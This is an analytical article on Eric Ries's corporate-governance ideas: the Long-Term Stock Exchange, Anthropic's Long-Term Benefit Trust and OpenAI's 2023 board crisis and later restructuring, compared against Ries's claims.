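# Eric Ries on Corporate Governance for AI Companies

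## From The Lean Startup to a stock exchange for long-term companies

Eric Ries (born 1978) is an American entrepreneur and writer, best known for *The Lean Startup* (2011), a management book that became a standard text for technology founders. Since the mid-2010s he has worked largely on corporate governance, the rules that determine who controls a company and for whose benefit. He argues that a company with a purpose beyond profit tends to lose that purpose once it succeeds, unless its legal structure stops investors from overriding it. He thinks this matters most for companies that build artificial intelligence. He also has a stake in the argument. He said in an interview for ImpactAlpha's *From lean startups to spiritual holding companies* that he had played a small role in designing the trust that elects part of the board of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models.

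*The Lean Startup* tells founders to treat a new company as a series of experiments. They release a "minimum viable product", the simplest version that real customers can try, and measure what those customers do. Then they either carry on or "pivot" to another plan. Ries had worked this way at IMVU, a social network he co-founded in 2004.

The Lean Startup method covers the search for a product that people want, but not who controls the company afterwards, an omission Ries came to regard as its great gap. In *I wrote the playbook that built Big Tech*, an excerpt from his book *Incorruptible*, Ries (2026) describes an evening he calls a wake, when nearly a thousand people gathered to honour a founder who had lost his company after years of pressure over its stock price. He writes that he had begun to feel he was "feeding one company after another into a meat grinder".

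Ries doesn't name that founder, but he names another in an interview for SaaS Club's *Do the 2-Page PBC Conversion Before You Take a Cent of Investment*. Jeff Lawson built the communications-software company Twilio and held shares with extra votes, which he agreed to give up seven years after the company went public. Activist investors, who buy shares in order to force changes, ousted him 199 days after the extra votes lapsed. Ries also cites a Harvard Law School study in which only 20% of founders running venture-backed companies still had the job three years after the stock market listing. That figure doesn't show how many companies lost their purpose, since a purpose can survive the founder's departure or decay while the founder is still there. Lawson was removed in January 2024, long after Ries had started work on a remedy, so the case illustrates Ries's view but can't be its origin.

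### What directors owe, and to whom

A corporate charter is the founding legal document that states a company's purpose and who elects its directors. Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where the usual charter allows the company to pursue "any lawful act or activity". Directors owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to put their interests before the directors' own. Shareholder primacy is the doctrine that directors must therefore run the company chiefly for the shareholders' financial benefit.

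Ries gives the example of Vectura, a British maker of inhalers for asthma and other lung diseases, which received two rival bids in 2021. A private-equity firm offered 155 pence a share, and the tobacco company Philip Morris offered 165. The board unanimously chose Philip Morris. According to Ries, it cited its fiduciary duty as the reason for taking the extra ten pence. Vectura was subject to British law, so the case doesn't show what Delaware courts would do.

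With an ordinary charter, the board would have had little choice. In a 1986 case about the cosmetics company Revlon, Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors who have decided to sell control of a company must seek the best price they can reasonably get. Ries oversimplifies when he traces this duty to the charter's "any lawful" wording. That clause only settles what business a company may do. The duty comes from court decisions about directors' loyalty, so rewriting an ordinary company's purpose clause would not by itself free its board to take the lower bid. Outside a sale, the same courts give directors wide discretion to spend money on customers, staff or research, provided they can connect the spending to shareholders' eventual benefit.

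A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public benefit named in its charter and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. If the imaginary Vectura were a PBC whose public benefit was helping people with lung disease, its board could turn the tobacco company down. Delaware's General Corporation Law protects such a decision if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in the outcome, and made a choice that a person of sound judgment could approve. Ries urges founders to convert before they take any investment. He says the filing is two pages long and takes about five minutes when only a few co-founders have to agree.

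If the PBC's board sold to Philip Morris anyway, patients, employees and the public could not sue over the neglected benefit. Under the Delaware statute, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can enforce the balancing duty, or $2 million worth if that is less and the company is listed on a national stock exchange. Those shareholders would collect the extra ten pence, and the legal protection for directors' judgment would cover the sale as readily as a refusal. PBC status lets a board keep to its mission but gives nobody except shareholders the power to insist on it, so a great deal still depends on who the shareholders are and how they vote.

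### An exchange with its own rules

Ries sketched the idea for the Long-Term Stock Exchange (LTSE) in *The Lean Startup* and began organising the project in 2015, with about $19 million from some 70 investors. He wanted to reverse "the epidemic of short-term thinking", as he told CNBC in a 2023 interview (quoted in CFO Brew, 2026). The exchange would let companies choose a market whose rules favoured long-term shareholders over short-term traders.

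His boldest proposed rule was tenure voting, which would give a share more votes the longer the same investor held it, up to ten times the ordinary number after ten years. Critics replied that the longest-standing shareholders are usually the founders, so the scheme could entrench them. Defenders considered it better than Lawson's dual-class shares because any investor could earn the extra votes by waiting. Early plans also restricted bonuses tied to short-term results and barred companies from issuing quarterly profit forecasts.

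A new exchange needs approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of American stock markets. LTSE first tried to get its listing standards approved in 2018 with a partner, the existing exchange IEX. That attempt failed. It is probably the setting of a story Ries has often told since, though he gives no date and doesn't identify his opponents.

Ries recounted on the podcast Startups for the Rest of Us that a group of hedge funds, governance experts and policymakers told him they would pressure each of his partners until the contracts collapsed. When he asked why they would bother with a doomed project, they said they feared it would succeed and draw attention away from the reforms they wanted. They offered to stop if LTSE made its listing standards the same as everyone else's. Ries was in London and called his American team in the middle of the night there.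 He told them that refusing would probably mean bankruptcy and that he would not blame anyone who wanted to accept. They all said no. He ended the night on the bathroom floor, sure that the company was dead, but now calls the episode the best thing that ever happened to it.

This account doesn't include his opponents' side. It also varies slightly, as Ries told SaaS Club that regulators were among the people who delivered the threat. One public, ordinary reason to oppose his plan was the worry that tenure voting would shield founders from their shareholders. His opponents may have sincerely shared that worry, even if they were as ruthless as he says.

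What LTSE eventually got through was milder. On 10 May 2019 the SEC approved it as a national securities exchange, which allowed it to run a market. The special listing standards followed separately. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change To Adopt Rule 14.425* (2019), the exchange filed them on 25 June 2019, as a requirement that listed companies "develop and publish" certain long-term policies. Each company has to write its policies around five principles. IR Magazine reported the first of them at the time, and the profile site me.sh reproduces the rest:

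- Companies should consider a broader group of stakeholders than their shareholders.
- They should measure success in years and decades.
- They should tie the pay of executives and directors to long-term performance.
- Their boards should explicitly oversee long-term strategy.
- They should engage with their long-term shareholders.

The team had refused to copy the other exchanges' rules, but these principles leave out tenure voting, the part of the plan that would have moved power between shareholders. IR Magazine also reported that the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large shareholders, welcomed the new version.

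A company drafts its own policies, and the exchange's regulatory staff decide whether they satisfy the rule. LTSE's *About Bladex* stresses that these staff are independent and that nobody else can make the decision. The company then publishes the policies on its website, where investors can compare them with its conduct. The exchange can expel a company that fails to comply. If the company is also listed on the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq, expulsion would do little more than embarrass it, since its shares would keep trading there. The principles also use "should" throughout, and because companies write their own policies, they can choose promises they expect to keep.

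### Three companies

Trading on the Long-Term Stock Exchange began in September 2020. According to Fortune (2021), sceptics said at the time that no board would consider listing anywhere but on the two big exchanges, because the risks were too high. IR Impact's *The Long-Term Stock Exchange gains first listing commitments* (2021) reported that the first companies, Twilio and Asana, which makes software for organising work, joined on 26 August 2021. Both kept their New York Stock Exchange listings.

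Twilio stayed on Ries's exchange for sixteen months. In December 2022, while trying to reach an operating profit, it reviewed its discretionary spending and announced that the costs of a second listing "were no longer justified" (Twilio, 2022). Lawson, the founder whom Ries presents as a victim of investor pressure, was still chief executive and still had his extra votes. He led the company off the exchange before the activists removed him.

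The clothing reseller ThredUp joined LTSE in 2023. Bladex, a Panamanian bank that finances Latin American trade, has also joined. ImpactAlpha counted three listed companies in 2026, these two and Asana, and LTSE presents the same three on its website. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq together list several thousand.

Ries considers the Long-Term Stock Exchange (LTSE) a success. He told Startups for the Rest of Us in May 2026 that it had made money the previous year, and that it was the first new venue for company listings with its own governance standards since Nasdaq opened more than fifty years ago. He told ImpactAlpha that it shows people can still build civic institutions. By that measure, winning regulatory approval for a new kind of exchange and keeping it running for six years is a real achievement. The profit is weaker evidence of success because, as Ries explains, every American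 exchange trades the stocks listed on all the others, so LTSE can earn money from trading without persuading any company to adopt its principles.

He can also point to influence beyond the three companies. In September 2025 the exchange petitioned the SEC to let all public companies report their results twice a year instead of every quarter, and LTSE has since announced that the SEC has formally proposed the idea. Ries speaks of "eliminating" quarterly reports, though the petition would only make them optional and would keep the rules on prompt disclosure of major events. It is hard to say how much credit the exchange deserves because, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Receives Petition to Scrap Quarterly Financial Reporting* (2025), the SEC's leaders had already endorsed the change when the petition arrived. If the rule does change, it will reach every public company through regulation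 rather than through the voluntary listing that Ries set out to build.

Ries explains the low number of listings by saying that executives tell him they would love to see everyone adopt his principles, but say they can't when he asks them to go first. A second listing costs money immediately, while the reward, more patient shareholders, is distant and hard to measure. LTSE reports that ThredUp's "long-term investor quality" is 132% greater than that of its publicly traded peers. But the exchange devised the score itself, and a company that volunteers for such a listing may have attracted patient investors anyway.

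A deeper difficulty follows from Ries's own theory. If investors push companies towards short-term profit, the companies under the most pressure are the least likely to volunteer for rules against that pressure, and the quickest to drop them when money is tight. Twilio could leave by deciding that the listing was a discretionary expense. A commitment in the charter is harder to drop because changing it normally takes a shareholder vote. It is harder still if someone other than the shareholders has to consent.

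Ries judges all this as the founder and no longer as a manager, although some accounts still list him in a post. Contrary Research, relying on an older version of the company's website, describes him as executive chair. He was chief executive of the parent company, LTSE Group, when the first listings were announced in 2021. By June 2023, LTSE (2023) was naming Maliz Beams as chief executive. In late November 2026, LTSE's leadership page listed Beams as both chief executive and chair of the group's board, and Ries only as founder, not as a manager or director. This agrees with what Ries said in 2026.

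The exchange has turned to AI without Ries in charge. On 1 December 2026 it announced that it had filed proposed AI safety standards with the SEC. The standards would require a yearly independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, along with public reporting, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). An outside examiner would be a tougher check than policies that companies write for themselves. But an exchange's listing standards bind only the companies that list there, and Anthropic, the AI developer that Ries advised, plans to go public on Nasdaq, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026) reported in October.

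## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and Ries's part in it, 2021 to 2026

Anthropic's charter gives its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to elect directors, so the company can't drop the trust as easily as Twilio dropped its listing on Ries's exchange. The trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic. Their job is to hold the company to its stated purpose of responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Ries presents the trust as a working example of his ideas.

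### Ries's account and the documents

Ries says an investor sent Anthropic's founders to him soon after they left OpenAI, and that he warned them what would happen to their company without legal protection. They were still working out their first funding round, he told the podcaster Aakash Gupta in *How to build a company that can't be corrupted* (2026). By his account, they thought the company would be worth trillions of dollars if it succeeded, and that the temptation to steal or misuse its technology would be immense. He says they defended the idea of a trust for two years while raising money, and finally enacted it in their Series C round, which closed in 2023.

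Anthropic gave a slightly different history from Ries's when it announced the trust in September 2023. The Series A investment documents from 2021 included a first version, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee. It wasn't due to elect a director until 2023, so the company used the time to look for weaknesses in the legal design, redraft it and choose trustees. The first large investors had therefore accepted a form of the arrangement from the start, though later investors may have resisted, as Ries implies.

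Anthropic doesn't name Ries in the announcement. It thanks John Morley of Yale Law School, David Berger, Amy Simmerman and other lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, and Noah Feldman and Seth Berman of Harvard Law School and Ethical Compass Advisors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an article on the design by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the company's outside counsel, for a Harvard Law School forum, credits Feldman and Berman and doesn't mention Ries either. These omissions are compatible with the small role he claims, since an early talk with the founders could have mattered without being acknowledged, but they leave his own account as the main evidence for what he did.

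Ries takes no credit for Anthropic's success and doesn't call the company perfect. He also admits his bias, saying that he played a role, "so of course I think it's great". He didn't tell Gupta whether he owns shares in Anthropic or was paid for his advice. The show notes for another interview, Lenny's Newsletter's *How to build a company that withstands any era*, include a warning that the host may have invested in the companies discussed, but no similar warning about Ries. It is therefore unclear whether he has a financial interest, but he does have a professional one, because he tells the Anthropic story in the book he is selling.

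### How the trust gets its power

The trust holds a special class of shares, called Class T, which have almost no investment value but let their holder elect and remove certain directors. According to Morley and colleagues, the original plan gave the trust one seat on a five-member board, then two, then three, a majority. Each step would come after a set time or once the company had raised a set amount of money. The charter scheduled the last step for 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic wanted a gradual start so that it could correct an untested design, and because it thought a young company works better with few people to consult.

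Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors to one-year terms, and they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. They may request any information they reasonably need for their work, but the company can refuse on some grounds, such as protecting customers' confidential information.

Trustees also get advance notice of certain major actions. One is the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) by loops, a LessWrong contributor who has gone through the charter. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, says the trust can stop company decisions. The trustees can do so only indirectly, by using the notice period to talk to the directors they elected, who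 can then vote against the plan.

The trustees also can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, because hiring and firing executives is the board's job. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share-offering documents deny the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees would have to replace the directors they elect with people willing to dismiss Amodei, and those directors would need a majority. Even then, he would keep his board seat, because the trust doesn't elect him.

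A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Most other changes to the trust need the consent of the trustees and of either the shareholders or, in the early years, the board. Anthropic calls the supermajority route a "failsafe", and designed the required supermajority to grow as the trust gained seats. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a rather weak source because it is partly machine-written, gives one threshold as 75% of the voting power until November 2025, excluding non-voting shares. It also mentions an alternative route through majorities of particular share classes.

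loops found no provision for overriding the trust when reading the charter as amended in September 2026. Class T shares can become ordinary shares only if the trust agrees. Any override must therefore be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published when loops wrote in October.

### Who holds the seats

Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs the trust, is the only one of the five original trustees who remains. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists three other trustees as of late October. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in July. The newest is the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs, whose arrival Kahn (2026) reported that month in *Anthropic adds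 Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The fifth seat was empty.

Ries describes the trustees as AI safety experts. That description fitted Paul Christiano, one of the first five trustees, who had founded the Alignment Research Center, but none of the four in office in October had made a career in AI safety research. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz took a similar view in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), writing after a close reading of the company's October filing that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

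The board has grown to seven seats, and the trust fills four of them. According to the anonymous essay *The Trust*, the trust's appointees first became a majority on 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic had announced more than $6 billion of investment by the end of 2024, so the trust had probably been entitled to a majority for some time before then.

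The trust's directors held a majority for about a month, until Jay Kreps, one of the four, resigned in May. The remaining three were Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and the former White House official Chris Liddell. The other board members were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom the investors elected. If the six split evenly, loops points out, the chief executive breaks the tie. The trustees hadn't replaced Kreps by 7 October 2026, so the trust lacked a working majority, though it could restore one by filling his seat.

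Going public would also change who votes on everything else. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 2 November, the company describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, and the founders | One per share, at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On a few matters only | None |
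| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors the trust doesn't choose | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |

The trust would keep its majority of board seats indefinitely, while the founders would control nearly everything else that shareholders decide. Lichtenberg explains that the founders' special share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of them still at the company. Mowshowitz finds that the founders can overrule the trust until then if the employees vote with them, and he expects the trust to run Anthropic afterward.

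The trust's power to elect most of Anthropic's board is meant to check management, but it also exempts the company from one of the ordinary checks. According to *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report published by KSL, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because of that power, so the committee that nominates its directors doesn't have to be independent. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

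### A dispute worked through

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that its testers think could help someone make a biological weapon. The trustees want to delay its release for six months. The largest investors want it on sale now because they fear losing customers to a rival, and management agrees.

With the board as it stood in October, the trust's three directors would vote to wait, the other three would vote to release the model, and Dario Amodei would break the tie in favor of release. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the empty seat with someone who shared their view, making the vote four to three for waiting.

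Suppose they do so and the investors try to remove the trust's directors. The investors can't vote them out, because only the trust can remove them. The investors could go to court, since Morley and colleagues say that shareholders who have held enough of the company for long enough can enforce the trust's terms. But the terms require the trustees to balance profit against the public benefit, so trustees who had weighed six months of lost sales against a possible biological attack would have a strong defence.

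The investors' other source of power is the supermajority vote. Suppose outside investors held 60% of the votes and insiders (founders and employees) held 40%. Under the old 75% threshold, the investors would fall 15 points short even if they all agreed, so they would need well over a third of the insiders' votes. If later funding rounds had cut the insiders' share to 25%, the investors could have reached the threshold alone.

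After the share offering, the investors couldn't win even an ordinary vote by themselves, because Amazon and Google would have no general votes and all the Class A shares together would have 49.9%. To override the trust, the investors would need the founders, while on Mowshowitz's reading the founders would need the employees rather than the investors. If management sided with the trustees, the investors would have hardly any formal power. This arrangement protects well against pressure from investors, which Ries worries about most, but much less well against the people who run the company.

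Investors would still have financial leverage over Anthropic. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic and also sell it much of that computing power. A large investor could decline to put in more money, or a supplier could demand better terms, without anyone voting on it.

### Is the trust powerless?

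*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the company's own descriptions of the trust to question its power. A supermajority of shareholders can rewrite the trust without the trustees' consent, and Anthropic hadn't said how large that supermajority must be. If a few large investors could reach it, the trustees would have power only as long as those investors approved of how they used it. The post also points to a clause that lets the company and its shareholders enforce the trust agreement. A reader of such posts also worried that an activist investor could buy enough shares to reach the threshold, install managers who cared only about profit, and sell once the price had risen.

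The enforcement clause lets shareholders sue trustees who neglect the trust's purpose. That right doesn't let them give the trustees orders, so the clause is less alarming than it looks. The law has to let somebody enforce this kind of trust, because it serves a purpose and has no named beneficiaries. Shareholders are still an odd choice, because the trust is supposed to restrain them and the people affected by Anthropic's AI have no such right.

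The critics' worry about the supermajority has a partial answer. Amazon's and Google's shares don't carry general votes, and the founders' 50.1% would block an activist for as long as it lasts, so investors couldn't abolish the trust by themselves. The worry about secrecy remains, and loops extends it to a second unpublished document, a voting agreement that might commit the trust to appointing directors in a particular way. The trust has put several people on the board, so it is now hard to defend the claim that it has no power at all. But it hasn't yet openly used that power against the wishes of the founders, who are the group best placed to take it away.

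### Does the structure explain Anthropic's courage?

Ries told Gupta that Anthropic's structure helps explain why it seems more courageous than other AI companies. His examples were its clash with the Pentagon and its decision to withhold a model it judged too dangerous to release. Most first-time founders "chicken out" when the stakes are high, he said, because nothing protects them if they stand by their convictions. He also credited Dario Amodei's character.

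In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* (2026). In early April, while that dispute continued, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems first.

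In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), political scientist Sarah Kreps says the real test of such a company comes when pursuing the public benefit hurts the company itself. Anthropic passed that test when it refused the Pentagon, since it risked losing government business and its standing with every military contractor. Its decision to withhold the model is a weaker case because it could still offer the model to chosen customers, and the announcement advertised the model's capabilities.

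Neither case shows that the trust influenced the decision. Amodei announced the Pentagon refusal under his own name, and no public evidence shows that the trustees or their directors pushed for it or overcame anyone who wanted to give in. The dates also weaken Ries's argument, because both decisions came before 14 April, when the trust first had a majority on the board.

A defender of Ries can answer that the trust's protection works without anyone having to use it. Investors elected only one director, so Amodei could defy the government without fearing that they would replace him. This is plausible and close to what Ries claims. But founders who control the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, get the same security without a trust. Telling the two explanations apart would require a case in which Anthropic's founders wanted the easier course and the trust's directors stopped them.

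On 24 February, the same week as the Pentagon refusal, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the public rules it sets itself for handling dangerous AI capabilities. It dropped a promise to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe enough, arguing that pausing alone would do little good while its competitors carried on. The trust was in place for both decisions, but it didn't prevent Anthropic from dropping the promise.

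## OpenAI's board crisis and restructuring as Ries reads them, 2023 to 2026

Unlike Anthropic's trustees, OpenAI's directors have openly opposed their company's management. In November 2023 they used their legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him were gone. Ries blames the outcome on how OpenAI had arranged its governance.

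### Five days in November

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and capped investors' returns. Microsoft put about $13 billion into the subsidiary but had no seat on the board. The nonprofit's directors controlled the whole organisation. OpenAI called the nonprofit "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" in its announcement of Sam Altman's dismissal, which Larks (2023) reposted as *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*.

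Four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Altman on 16 November, and the company announced it the next day. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur. The only reason they gave publicly was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted by the law firm Foley, 2024). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his post as board chair and quit in protest.

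By Monday the board had installed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive, and Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman a new research division to run. More than 95% of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the two men returned, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* (2023). Sutskever signed it too. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman was coming back. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

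### Ries's diagnosis

All of Ries's traceable comments on the crisis date from 2026. He and the AI researcher Jeremy Howard launched their own AI company, Answer.AI, on 12 December 2023, three weeks after Altman's return. The launch announcement, *A new old kind of R&D lab* (Howard, 2023), praises OpenAI's research and gives Ries's view that the right corporate governance is the key foundation, but doesn't mention the crisis. The chapter list for their May 2024 interview with Unsupervised Learning, *Eric Ries and Jeremy Howard (Answer.ai) on the Biggest Mistakes*, includes AI regulation but not OpenAI's board. Ries may have posted about the crisis at the time, but he offers his current diagnosis in hindsight.

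Ries gave his fullest account of the board crisis in *How to build a company that can't be corrupted*, which Aakash Gupta recorded before Ries's book came out on 26 May 2026. OpenAI "only ever had one board", he said, which he considers a big mistake. That board had to hire and fire the chief executive itself. It tried to fire Altman during a tender offer, a sale in which outside investors buy shares that employees can't otherwise sell. Altman had personally negotiated the sale, the employees were about to make millions from it, Microsoft had received no notice, and the other investors "were all tied to Sam". The directors therefore had only formal power, while the employees, the investors and Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, had control in practice.

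Most of this is accurate. In 2023 the for-profit subsidiary had no board of its own. Ries adds that Altman used to brag that his directors could dismiss him, and Altman did tell Bloomberg that June, "The board can fire me. I think that's important." Microsoft did get about a minute's notice.

The tender offer was also real, and would have valued OpenAI at $86 billion, according to Sacra's investment research note *OpenAI governance by force*. Foley confirms that the sale was back on track once Altman returned. Sacra puts the pay of OpenAI's technical staff at $925,000 a year or more, only about a third of it in cash, so each was earning at least $600,000 a year in equity. Someone with several years there could well have expected millions. "All the employees" is too strong, since recent hires had little to sell. Sacra doesn't establish that Altman negotiated the sale personally, but it directly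 links the growth of the employees' equity to his skill at raising money, which supports the substance of Ries's claim.

His remark about the investors is the weakest part. Khosla Ventures had put in $50 million, and at the planned price its stake was worth $4.3 billion. Even an investor with no tie to Altman would want the company to survive with that much at risk.

Ries also leaves out a non-financial motive. Both the employees and the directors claimed to be defending OpenAI's mission. In their letter, the employees complained that the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Ries told Gupta that a good structure can protect an existing ethos, his word for a purpose shared inside the company, but can't create one. By that standard, the disagreement over OpenAI's mission was a second problem, which a better structure would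 not have solved.

### Bad directors, a bad chief executive or a bad design

Ries attributes the episode to the number of governing bodies and what each had to do, while Altman attributes it to the choice of directors. In a January 2025 blog post, Altman called it "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included", and wrote that he had learned the importance of a board with diverse viewpoints and broad experience.

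Toner blames Altman's conduct. In an interview that Fortune (2024) covered in May, she accused him of being repeatedly dishonest with the board. DeepLearning.AI's *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives some of the directors' evidence. Altman had told them that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. He hadn't told them that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. They were also surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he didn't benefit from it.

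If Toner is right, the board's trouble began well before the tender offer. Directors who meet a few times a year depend on the chief executive for most of what they know, and OpenAI's directors had stopped believing Altman. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board, concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. A year later, in *OpenAI #12*, Mowshowitz judged that any responsible board would have voted to remove him if the reported facts were true. He also thought the directors had prepared and explained the decision badly.

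Other critics blamed the unusual design itself. Mathews (2023) wrote in Fortune during the crisis that if the board gave way, it would prove that Altman's structure had failed, because OpenAI could not take billions from a big technology company and stay free of its control. The law professor Jesse Fried goes further. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits*, Fried (2026) argues that "mission" directors are themselves a risk, especially at OpenAI, because they answer to no investor and may sacrifice profits without doing humanity any good. He cites as a precedent the "spectacular failure" of Ben & Jerry's, where Unilever agreed in 2000 to share control with independent directors whom it couldn't remove and who chose their own successors.

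Mathews's objection is harder for Ries to answer than Fried's. Ries can cite foundation-controlled companies that have lasted a century, but a maker of lenses or insulin does not depend on any single backer the way OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computers. Adding a board would not have reduced that dependence.

### Would trustees have changed the outcome?

Ries's remedy is a mission lock vehicle, a separate entity such as a trust or foundation that holds the board to the company's mission. He told Gupta that a single decision-making body is "intrinsically unstable", like a government without separate branches.

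If OpenAI had had such trustees in 2023, with the power to appoint a separate board to run the business, they could have filled the board's empty seats before the crisis. Three directors had left earlier that year, and the remaining six couldn't agree on replacements. The trustees might have chosen people who had managed a large company and would have warned Microsoft, lined up a successor and waited for the share sale to close.

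Two tiers would have helped again when OpenAI's employees demanded that the board resign. That board was also the only body guarding the mission, so responsibility for both the company and its mission passed to new people at once. The lower board could instead have resigned while the trustees stayed and chose the next one.

It's much less likely that the trustees could have kept Altman out. If they had supported the dismissal, the employees could have made them the same threat, and Microsoft's job offer would have been just as good. If the employees had left, the trustees would have controlled a company with no researchers. The nonprofit had hardly any staff of its own to defend it, because its employees had moved to the for-profit years before. The trustees would also have known less than the directors, because they were one step further from the company, and Toner complained that even the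 directors couldn't get reliable information.

So Ries's account of where the power lay explains the defeat better than his point about the number of boards. A single board might have won if it had waited for the tender offer to close and then published its evidence, while even two boards would probably have lost if they had acted during the sale and said almost nothing.

### From one board to two

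On 27 December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The for-profit would become a public benefit corporation and run the business. The nonprofit would receive shares in it and spend the proceeds on charitable work in areas such as health and education.

Investors had pushed for the change. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't convert within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank led a $40 billion round on terms that let it cut its contribution if the restructuring wasn't finished by the end of the year. These terms are a clear example of what Ries calls financial gravity, the pressure that pulls successful companies away from their mission towards short-term profit. They are better evidence for his theory than the events of November 2023, when investors were trying to undo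 a decision the board had made without warning them.

OpenAI reversed the central part of the plan on 5 May 2025. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the conversion on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, and Microsoft received about 27%. The conversion removed the cap on investors' returns.

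The attorneys general let the deal through on several conditions:

- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission and not the shareholders' returns.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to halting the release of a model, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.
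- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the company but may attend its board's meetings.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors must not sit on the company's board.

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N. Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026), who belong to a coalition critical of the restructuring, point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that these shares are separate from the Foundation's 26% stake, so it could sell the whole stake and still choose the board. They also warn that the company's articles don't define the "safety and security decisions" over which the Foundation has sole authority. If the company's directors called the release of a model a commercial decision and the committee called it a safety decision, the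 articles wouldn't settle who was right.

### How far this meets Ries's test

OpenAI now formally has the two tiers that Ries says it lacked, and his statement that it "only ever had one board" was out of date when he made it. The Foundation also has broader appointment power than Anthropic's trust, since it can appoint the company's whole board and the trust elects a majority.

In October 2025, however, the two boards had the same members, except that Kolter sat only on the Foundation's. Altman sat on both, so he belonged to the body that was supposed to hold his own board to account, whereas no Anthropic executive is a trustee. Any Foundation director other than Kolter who judged the company's board would have been judging himself or herself too. This arrangement is much closer to a single board than to the separate branches of government Ries has in mind.

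The overlap has shrunk a little. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. If he doesn't also join the company's board, he and Kolter make up the required two. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that he didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low.

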